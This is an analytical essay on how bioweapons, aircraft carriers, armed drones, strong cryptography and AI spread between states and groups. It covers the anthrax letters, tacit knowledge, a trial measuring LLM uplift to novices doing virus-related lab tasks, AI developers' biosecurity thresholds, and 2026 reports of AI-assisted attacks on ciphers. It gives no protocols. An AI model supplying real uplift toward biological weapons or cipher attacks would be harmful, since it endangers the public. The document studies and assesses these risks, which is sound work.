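The anthrax letters sent to news organisations and members of the US Congress in September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's institute for research on infectious diseases, had acted alone. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades, and he had the bacteria and the equipment. His night hours in the laboratory rose sharply just before the mailings, and investigators said he could give no satisfactory reason for them.

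No court tested the case, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. Investigators had earlier spent years on another scientist, Steven Hatfill. They eventually cleared him, and the government paid millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. But if the FBI was right about Ivins, the deadliest biological attack in American history came from inside a government defence programme.

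Aum's effort and the anthrax letters are the only known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, according to Bleek. Cruder attacks are easier. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill, though none died.

### Tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes these failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and working with others and can't fully write down. An experienced scientist may not notice something she does that makes an experiment succeed. Her published method will then leave it out, but a newcomer who works beside her for months may pick it up.

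Some of this knowledge belongs to teams. A group that has worked together for years can do things that no single member could explain, and it loses much of that ability when it breaks up. Hiring one former weapons scientist may therefore not help a new programme much, because he comes without the colleagues who knew the rest.

Turning a dangerous germ into a weapon also takes a lot of work. Someone has to produce enough of it, keep it alive and find a way to spread it. Each stage needs different people, and mistakes at one stage can ruin the work of the others. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that secrecy makes all this worse, because people hiding from the police or foreign spies cannot freely ask for advice or compare notes. She finds the same problems in South Africa's small programme under apartheid and in Aum's.

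This account explains quite well why some programmes went badly, but it is less good at explaining why most countries never started one. Switzerland and Denmark have excellent biologists and large drug companies, and they could surely build the skills over a decade. As far as anyone knows, their governments have not tried. The Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk also eventually developed an anthrax weapon, so the need for tacit knowledge delays a rich and determined state more than it stops one.

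Low demand explains much of why biological weapons stayed rare. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue in a 2025 article, summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), that states have struggled to find a good military use for biological weapons and suffer politically for being associated with them. Germs act slowly, and a contagious disease may spread back to the country that released it. President Richard Nixon gave up the United States' biological weapons in 1969, when the country already had thousands of nuclear warheads and little reason to encourage a cheaper weapon that poorer countries might copy. According to the State Department, North Korea's suspected delivery methods include sprayers and poison pens. These would suit an assassin but do little to deter an invasion.

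Neither explanation is very reassuring about a group like Aum, which wanted mass death and cared little about retaliation. The main protection against such a group is the difficulty of building a biological weapon.

### Is the work getting easier?

Many biologists think that protection is weakening. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the subject, Adalja (2015) sets out the usual argument that new tools have simplified experiments that once took great skill, and that the germs are everywhere. An American commission on weapons of mass destruction relied on this kind of reasoning in 2008 when it warned of an attack, most likely biological, by 2013, but no attack on the scale it feared took place.

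The argument could still be right even though its date was wrong. In 2017 a small Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, using DNA ordered from a company. The work cost about $100,000 and took around six months. A few decades earlier, no laboratory could have done it. But the team included experts on that family of viruses, so the experiment showed that skilled people could now do far more and revealed little about what beginners could do.

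AI might help beginners in a way that earlier tools did not, because they can ask it questions. Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of tacit knowledge, lists several worries in *AI and bio threat assessments*: chatbots could teach people to handle dangerous germs, specialised AI could help design new ones, and automated laboratories could run experiments for distant customers. The laboratories may be the most serious challenge to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, because a robot that does the work reliably reduces the need for hands-on skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a beginner can't tell when a chatbot is wrong, and that even perfect instructions don't teach someone to work in a laboratory.

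### A trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. A random half could use only the internet. The other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. In the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants or told them which materials to use.

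The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. If ten people in a hundred would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would with AI. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, or about seven to 26 people.

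The trial was too small to show much more. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Parts of the trial support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a skill. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a teacher, though this work is supposed to require one in person. Some tacit knowledge may be easier to pick up alone than biologists had assumed.

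The trial did not test the steps a real attacker would find hardest. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials, hide their work or make a weapon. The trial also did not test today's AI. Most of the models were released in the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

### What AI developers have concluded

AI developers set thresholds for this danger, and they add safeguards when they think a model may have crossed one. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, and the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert create a dangerous new kind. Anthropic similarly distinguishes helping people with basic scientific training from helping state programmes.

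In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 that August, though neither company said it had proof that its model was that capable. In a small trial by Anthropic, people with Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people with only the internet. That effect is much larger than the one Hong and colleagues found, but the trial scored only written plans, and producing a good plan is still far from completing a successful experiment.

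A later assessment found the same gap at a higher level of skill. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 helped people write virology protocols with fewer critical errors than earlier models had, but that the remaining errors would still have made the protocols fail. The company kept its stronger safeguards and said that ruling out the higher threshold was becoming difficult. These companies are assessing their own products, although finding greater risk costs them money.

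Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later, after the companies had released newer models.

### Information and working capability

Information about anthrax was available in public libraries for decades, but wider publication did little to increase the small number of people who could make a weapon from it. Nearly all of them worked in state programmes, where they had colleagues, equipment and years to work through mistakes.

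AI that supplies more information may therefore help trained people first, because they can spot a chatbot's mistakes and ask better questions, while a novice may spend a week following a mistake. The State Department thinks China can probably use public AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons. If so, AI might strengthen existing programmes before it creates many new ones. But even a small chance of success for each new group matters if a great many try.

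The history of biological weapons is a poor guide to how AI itself will spread. The staff at Stepnogorsk had the instructions and the samples but still needed the designers to work with them in person. Someone who copies an AI model's file, by contrast, also gets much of what its developers learned by trial and error.

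## Which militaries adopted aircraft carriers and armed drones

An army that obtains a new weapon or AI model still has to learn to fight with it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a force's capacity to adopt a new weapon, its "adoption capacity", depends on money and organisational capital. The money needed depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Organisational capital is the force's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights.

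The theory also predicts which states gain from a new weapon. When a weapon is expensive but suits existing habits, rich and powerful states get it first and pull further ahead. A cheap weapon that requires new habits can hurt those states, because they have the most invested in the old way of fighting. Weapons that are expensive and also require new habits spread slowest, and states that master them can keep the lead for decades. Horowitz writes that states that cannot adopt a weapon can instead counter it, find allies or move towards neutrality.

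Organisational capital is the theory's weak point because nobody can measure it directly. When Horowitz tested the theory on terrorist groups and suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two political scientists who study military technology, argued in an exchange on the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF that size would be a better measure. Without an agreed measure, analysts may call a military inflexible simply because it failed to adopt an innovation.

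### How Britain lost its lead in carriers

Aircraft carriers are expensive and hard to operate. The American carrier Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion, not counting its aircraft or escorts. Pilots need long training to land on a short, moving deck, and the deck crew has to fuel, arm and move dozens of aircraft in a cramped space.

Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. In 1939 Britain had seven carriers, more than the United States or Japan, but far fewer modern planes to fly from them. The Royal Air Force had taken over the navy's aircraft in 1918, and the navy did not get full control back until 1939. Few airmen reached senior naval posts in those years, and many admirals saw planes mainly as a way to find targets for battleships.

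The US Navy set up an aviation bureau in 1921, and in 1926 Congress required carrier captains to be qualified aviators. The navy tested ideas in large annual exercises, including one in 1929 in which planes from the carrier Saratoga made a mock raid on the Panama Canal. Japan's naval pilots learned from a British training mission in the early 1920s. By 1941 Japan had grouped six carriers into a single force, which attacked Pearl Harbor with about 350 planes.

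Britain could afford carriers but fell behind, in good part because of organisation, though geography mattered too. The Royal Navy expected to fight within range of enemy airfields in Europe, so it gave its newer carriers armoured decks that left less room for planes. Once the war started, industrial strength mattered more. Japan lost four carriers at Midway in June 1942 and could not replace them quickly, whereas the United States commissioned 17 large Essex-class carriers before the war ended.

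Fewer than ten navies can launch jets from ships today. The Soviet Union put much more effort into submarines and long-range missiles that could sink carriers than into carriers of its own. Thailand bought a small carrier from Spain in the 1990s, but within a few years it had hardly any jets fit to fly from it. China bought an unfinished Soviet hull from Ukraine in 1998, put it into service in 2012 and commissioned its first carrier with catapults in November 2025. Having nuclear weapons does not reliably predict having carriers. Italy and Spain operate carriers but have no nuclear weapons, and three nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, have never built or bought a carrier.

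### Fifty-four states with armed drones

Armed drones spread much faster. The best-documented kind is the medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drone, an aircraft that can circle for many hours, fire missiles and return to base. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones in 2013, according to *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) by Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group. Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016) counted at least ten countries. The November 2026 edition of Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* lists 54 states, and eight more that are close to operating them. These counts use slightly different definitions, but the differences are far too small to explain the growth.

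Since the start of 2021, Turkey has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones. Its Bayraktar TB2 costs about $5 million, according to Canadian Naval Review's *International Drone SITREP*. Togo, Kosovo and the Maldives have TB2s. India, which has nuclear weapons, worked on its own armed drone for more than a decade before giving up. It now expects to receive American ones in 2029.

Some of the 54 states can hardly use their drones, as Horowitz's theory would predict. In 2019 an American military report suggested that crashes and poor maintenance had left Iraq with one working Chinese CH-4. Jordan was so unhappy with its CH-4s that it put them up for sale. Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan may have bought their drones mainly for prestige. Niger received six TB2s in 2022 before it had finished training crews or building a base.

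But a country can buy some of the skills and support it needs to operate armed drones along with the drones themselves. Qatar's pilots took a four-month course, and the manufacturer promised two years of further support. In eastern Libya, contractors probably fly the drones for a force that lacks the skills. Nobody sells a trained carrier crew in this way. Being able to buy training and operators helps explain why drones spread further than their price alone would suggest.

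*Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports on a dataset of 1,959 military drones, not all of them armed, that 34 African states have acquired since 1980. More than half arrived after 2019. These governments gained a weapon that only a few rich states had before, without their citizens gaining any control over it. In December 2023 a Nigerian strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival. In September 2026 a drone hit the home of a prominent opposition figure in Somalia, and protests followed.

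Small drones have spread beyond governments. Islamic State fitted consumer drones with devices that dropped grenades and mortar shells, which Paterson and Khalil (2026) say in *The ungoverned sky* took very little technical skill. In Myanmar, armed groups build drones from commercial parts and share designs with one another, as Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) describe in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, reports that more than 65 non-state groups have drones, though some use them only to watch the enemy. But more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups are in the Middle East and North Africa, according to War on the Rocks.

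### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's TB2 drones destroyed many Russian vehicles in the first months of the 2022 invasion. Russia then organised its air defences, and observers have rarely seen a TB2 there since August 2022. Small drones took over much of the TB2's role. Many are quadcopters that cost hundreds of dollars each and that a pilot steers into a target while watching live video. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, reports that drones now cause more casualties than any other weapon in the war (IISS 2026). It also calls Ukraine arguably the most contested place in the world for radio signals, since both sides constantly jam them.

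Expensive drones have done badly elsewhere too. Small Wars Journal reports that the United States has lost more than 70 Predators and Reapers, worth over $1 billion, to the Houthis in Yemen and to Iran, although both had limited air defences. Goxho (2026), in a policy brief for Belgium's Egmont Institute, argues that cheap drones are undermining the assumptions behind the Western habit of fighting from a safe distance, though states still choose drones over ground troops to avoid casualties and keep costs low.

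Drones that cost a few hundred dollars each are still expensive to buy by the million. In *Drohnenweltmeister braucht Drohnen*, an article in the German newspaper junge Welt, Lars Lange cites a Ukrainian figure of 2.2 million drones made in 2024. Ukraine's drone and electronics factories used only about 37 per cent of their capacity that year because the government could not pay for more. Cheap drones help the poorer side in a short fight, but the richer side can buy more of them if the war is long.

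The number of drones an army has is also a poor measure of how well it uses them. Russia's drone branch has about 87,000 people, more than the whole British Army, according to Institute for the Study of War figures in Adevărul's *Noua forță de drone a Rusiei, mai mare decât armata Marii Britanii*. Britain had trained about 3,000 soldiers to fly drones by early 2026, and the Parachute Regiment's charity had spent about £10,000 on hobby racing drones for practice. Airforce Technology's *Nearly 8,000 UxS delivered to the UK in the last 18 months* reports that British forces received about 7,900 uncrewed systems in that period while Britain sent Ukraine more than ten times as many.

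Sending them to the country at war was sensible. But Britain can afford drones, as it could once afford carriers, and Martin (2026), in *Drones Have Changed The Face Of Warfare*, asks whether disputes inside the Ministry of Defence are slowing Britain down. The air force already puts its fighters in hangars and hardened shelters at night because it is worried about drone attacks, according to Militarnyi's *Britain Begins Sheltering Fighter Jets in Hardened Hangars Amid Drone Attack Threats* (2026).

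| Weapon | Rough cost of one | What the user has to organise | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft carrier | Billions of dollars | Escorts, air crews, deck crews and new naval tactics | A few navies |
| Medium-altitude armed drone | About $5 million for a TB2 | A base, pilots and image analysts, some of them for hire | 54 states |
| Small attack drone | Hundreds of dollars | Little for one attack, a great deal for an army | Many states and armed groups |

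### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), an article by Gilli and Gilli in the journal Security Studies, calls fears about the spread of drone warfare "significantly exaggerated" because a drone is only one part of a system. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argue that many countries cannot afford the network that supports drones or run it well, so drones would not redistribute military power.

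They were right about large drones that need satellite links and protection from air defences, but they underestimated what buyers could do with less. The TB2 can work over an ordinary radio link, and a small quadcopter needs little more than a pilot with a headset. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) treats drones as part of a long contest between hiding aircraft and finding them. The TB2's disappearance from Ukraine supports that view. The casualties from small drones are harder to explain this way, because an army can lose thousands of these drones and keep attacking.

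*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become harder to copy because they are more complex. Germany needed only about three years to build a rival to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 that made older ones obsolete. China took much longer to field a stealth fighter to rival the American F-22, even though it had access to world markets and could steal files through computer networks. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

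Complexity makes copying harder because any part may interfere with any other. A hundred parts form 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand form almost half a million. Engineers find many of the faults only by building and testing. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, like that of the Soviet anthrax makers, so a stolen blueprint doesn't include it. A country copying the design also needs an advanced industry to use the blueprint. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology: Part II* (The Diplomat, 2019), a reply to a critic, the Gillis wrote that China was still behind in jet engines and aerospace software.

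The critic, Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, pointed out in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that Dreadnought combined existing technologies, while stealth came from new research. If so, this difference may explain better than the passage of a century why the F-22 was harder to copy. Farley preferred to compare Dreadnought with precision-guided weapons, which also combine existing technologies and which China seems to have mastered better than stealth.

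China's record since then has weakened the claim that it could not catch up soon. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the F-22, and China has built several hundred. Outsiders can't be sure how well it would perform in combat. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from the American research organisation MITRE, attributes most of China's military capabilities to absorbing foreign technology but agrees that advanced systems are hard to copy. *Why China Has Already Caught Up With the United States?* (Sims, Lee and Lee, 2025) goes further, but it counts technologies such as AI and 5G towards national power, which doesn't show whether China can match a particular American jet. The Gillis seem to be right that copying takes longer than it did in 1906, but a delay of a decade or so is far from a permanent monopoly.

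### What an army needs besides the model

AI in warfare probably follows both patterns, depending on the job. Some Ukrainian long-range drones guide themselves at the end of a flight using machine vision, software that recognises a target in a camera image. Once somebody has trained the software, an army can copy it onto another drone for almost nothing, and an enemy who captures the drone may be able to extract it. For jobs like this, AI will spread much as cheap drones have.

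Using AI to run a whole battle is closer to operating a carrier. In the ChinaTalk podcast *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, one speaker argued, and Horowitz agreed, that AI matters most when it combines phone records, radio signals, and satellite and radar images into a single picture for commanders. An army that copied the AI model would still need the satellites and sensors, chips to run it, and communications that survive jamming. It would also need its own data. The Ukrainian system OCHI had collected about two million hours of drone video by late 2024, and an army at peace could not gather similar footage.

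Officers can also trust a machine too readily (automation bias) or ignore good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares both tendencies among people at the US Military Academy and the general public. Training is often slow to catch up with purchases. Small Wars Journal's *Monthly Drone Report* (2026) describes a widening gap between the drones armies are buying and the changes they have made to training and command.

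AI also differs from carriers in who pays to develop it. Navies had to fund carriers themselves, whereas civilian companies develop most AI for civilian customers. *System on System Competition in Defense Innovation* describes the Pentagon as one of dozens of large participants in the market for technology with both civilian and military uses. Horowitz's theory implies that this should help AI spread, because a military can buy much of what it needs. It also gives the state less control over the supply. According to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), the United States tries to win firms over with contracts, while China and Russia deliberately merge civilian and military work.

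Rich states therefore start with an advantage in the most demanding uses of AI, but they can waste it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, notes that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany used it better in the Second. It adds that even if a superintelligent AI designed a missile defence, factories would still need time to build it. It also warns that many states depend on Chinese manufacturers for drone parts, so China could restrict the supply of a weapon that dozens of armies and armed groups now use.

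Organisational knowledge can spread as well, especially during a war. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons and develop weapons together. All but Iran have nuclear weapons. North Korea is far too poor to build a carrier fleet, but its soldiers have fought beside Russia's against Ukraine and have seen how a modern army uses drones.

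## How states lost control of cryptography

Almost anyone with a phone can use strong encryption, whereas an air force needs pilots and bases to use armed drones well. Even so, a few governments had nearly all the best cryptography until the 1970s. By 2000, they had lost control over who could use it.

### Why governments had the best codes

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and the reader needs a key to unscramble it. Until the 1970s, the sender and reader needed the same key in advance, so somebody had to deliver it. An unbreakable cipher had been public knowledge since the 1920s, but it requires a new random key for each message, as long as the message itself. Embassies could use it because couriers brought them the keys. A shop could not send a courier to every customer.

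Governments also had most of the experts. Signals agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), intercept foreign messages and protect their own governments' messages. They hired many of the best mathematicians in the field and kept their work secret. Outsiders therefore found it hard to know whether a cipher was secure, because the only real test is for skilled people to try to break it and fail.

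When American banks began to need encryption, the NSA still influenced how strong it would be. IBM designed the cipher that became the government's Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and the NSA persuaded the company that a key of 56 bits, or binary digits, was long enough. That allows about 72 quadrillion keys. Two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, estimated that a $20 million machine, which few organisations except the NSA could afford, could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

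### A secret that academics found again

James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that two people could in principle communicate secretly without sharing a key first. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ told the NSA, but computers were slow and neither agency is known to have made much use of the idea in the 1970s. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until December 1997.

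Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of this when they published the same idea in November 1976. Their method is much like Williamson's. Suppose Ann and Bill agree openly on the numbers 2 and 11. Ann secretly picks 3, works out 2³, which is 8, divides it by 11 and sends Bill the remainder, 8. Bill secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴, which is 16, and sends Ann the remainder, 5. Ann raises Bill's 5 to the power of her secret 3 and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4. Bill raises Ann's 8 to the power of his secret 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share a key, 4, that neither of them sent. An eavesdropper could find secrets this small by trial and error, but nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

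In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. Ann multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use it to scramble a message to her, but unscrambling the message requires the two primes. Multiplying 53 by 61 is easy, but working out those primes from 3,233 takes longer, and the gap grows enormously with the size of the primes. Ann can also use her primes to sign a document so that anyone can check the signature and nobody else can forge it. Strangers could now exchange secrets and prove who they were, and online shopping later depended on both.

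Academic publication ended GCHQ's lead, which had lasted between two and six years, depending on the discovery. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineers' association that published much of this work that it might be breaking arms export law. The researchers checked with university lawyers and went ahead. The Atomic Energy Act made nuclear information secret wherever it came from, but no law did the same for cryptography. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, considered asking for similar powers but settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send him papers before publishing them.

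### PGP, Clipper and the export rules

The US government could still restrict exports. It classed strong encryption as a munition, and by the early 1990s companies could easily get permission to sell a product abroad only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Some companies also sold the weak version at home to avoid making two versions.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He hurried to finish it because a Senate bill urged communications companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages. Other people put PGP on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Customs officers investigated Zimmermann for nearly three years before prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally take out of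 the country and type into a computer. After PGP, keeping strong encryption from ordinary people would have meant removing free software from computers worldwide.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed. The chip would encrypt phone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of the key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt calls. Clipper was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government bought a phone with the chip. Foreign customers had even less reason to want one. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. The flaw was embarrassing, but Clipper would probably have failed without it because so few people bought the phones.

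Lawsuits put pressure on the government but never settled whether its export rules on encryption violated the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled that computer code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed. The full appeals court decided to rehear the case but never ruled on it, because the government changed the rules. Another court had already ruled against Philip Karn, an engineer who was allowed to export a book of code but not a disk containing the same code.

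Commercial demand probably mattered more. Web companies wanted strong encryption so that customers would trust them with card numbers. The export version of the Netscape browser used 40-bit encryption, which a French student broke in eight days in 1995. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American firms were losing sales to foreign competitors, and foreign governments and criminals could buy strong encryption anyway. More than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the rules. In January 2000 the government relented and let companies export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. The next year it replaced the Data Encryption Standard with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), designed by two Belgian cryptographers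 who had won an open contest.

### What the agencies kept

The NSA and GCHQ could no longer decide who used strong encryption, but they could still read a great deal. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. The documents showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly influencing the design of commercial products to make communications sent through them easier to read.

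One likely target was a random-number generator in a federal standard. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, so an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers doesn't have to break the cipher. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that whoever designed the generator could have built in a way to predict its output. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. The company denied knowingly putting in a back door.

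The agencies could also get messages before anyone encrypted them. American companies handed over customers' data under legal orders, and GCHQ and the NSA copied traffic from unencrypted links between Google's data centres. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence had also secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to many governments. According to a 2020 investigation by the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, its customers included India and Pakistan, so a government could have its own nuclear weapons and still depend on another country for its codes.

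These methods often stop working once people learn of them. Google encrypted its internal links after the Snowden leak, and in 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of about a billion users so that even the company could not read them. Encryption also helped criminals, and the FBI responded by secretly running its own encrypted phone service, Anom. Criminals bought about 12,000 of the phones before the FBI revealed the operation in 2021. Agencies can still spy on many of the people they target, but reading everybody's messages has become much harder.

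### Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Jade Leung (2019) studies cryptography as one of three cases of what she calls strategic general-purpose technologies, those that could be worth a great deal to the economy and also affect national security. Leung, who later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the politics of such a technology follow a fairly predictable course. At first the state and firms need each other, since the state wants what the firms can make and both pay for research. As the technology matures, the state tries to stop firms and researchers from passing it to foreign adversaries.

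| Technology | Emergence and promise | Commercialisation and proliferation | Consolidation and contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | From 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | From 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | 1991–2000, with a second stage from 2001 |
| AI | 1956–2012 | From 2013 | Not yet reached in 2019 |

Leung concludes that the model fits much of the history in all three cases. Governments kept trying to impose control, but with very different results. After American companies helped China investigate a failed rocket launch, Congress put commercial satellites back under arms export rules in 1999. European firms began selling satellites with no American parts, and Congress loosened the rules in 2013. In biotechnology, American officials asked two journals in 2011 to leave out how researchers had made bird flu spread between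 mammals, but the journals published full versions in 2012. The model is therefore better at predicting whether a state will try to control a technology than whether it will succeed. All three cases are American, and events might go differently in China, where the state has much more power over firms and universities.

Leung's predictions for AI have mostly held up. She expected the US government to use export controls more, and in October 2022 it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Chips are easier to control than code was. People anywhere could rebuild RSA from a few pages of mathematics, but even someone who knows how to train a frontier model needs thousands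 of chips to do it.

She also expected AI companies to come under more pressure to serve national security, and researchers to lose political influence. The second prediction was bold in 2019, because protests by Google's staff had just pushed the company out of a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video. But in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and that summer the Pentagon offered four AI developers, including Google, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Staff can still be powerful when they act together. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he returned within days.

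The prediction about legislation has been least accurate in the United States. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still describing what AI legislation should include, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

By 2026 AI was also helping people break or weaken codes. In July Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, available only to selected users, had helped improve attacks on a simplified version of AES and on HAWK, an experimental digital signature system. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, HAWK's designers withdrew it from an American standards contest the next day. Claude took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it.

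In November Google DeepMind, working with the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria, announced results on RSA with 1,024-bit keys, a size already retired. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that DeepMind's AI agents made the best known attack 1,600 times more efficient. The attack forges signatures, but only if the attacker controls about half of the data being signed.

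Governments were already replacing RSA and similar systems because a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could break them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements, known as post-quantum standards, in 2024. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released papers showing that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of these standards. The attack needs a quantum computer and beats older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Outside cryptographers said it would take far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

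The NSA issued a more serious warning two days later. It told operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography because AI companies had privately disclosed new discoveries. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, quotes an American official as saying the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers.

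CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other American cybersecurity offices issued a joint statement the same day, saying the discoveries affected some cryptography now in use but were not "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected systems. They expected criminals and hostile states to gain such abilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, then urged everyone to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces their statement.

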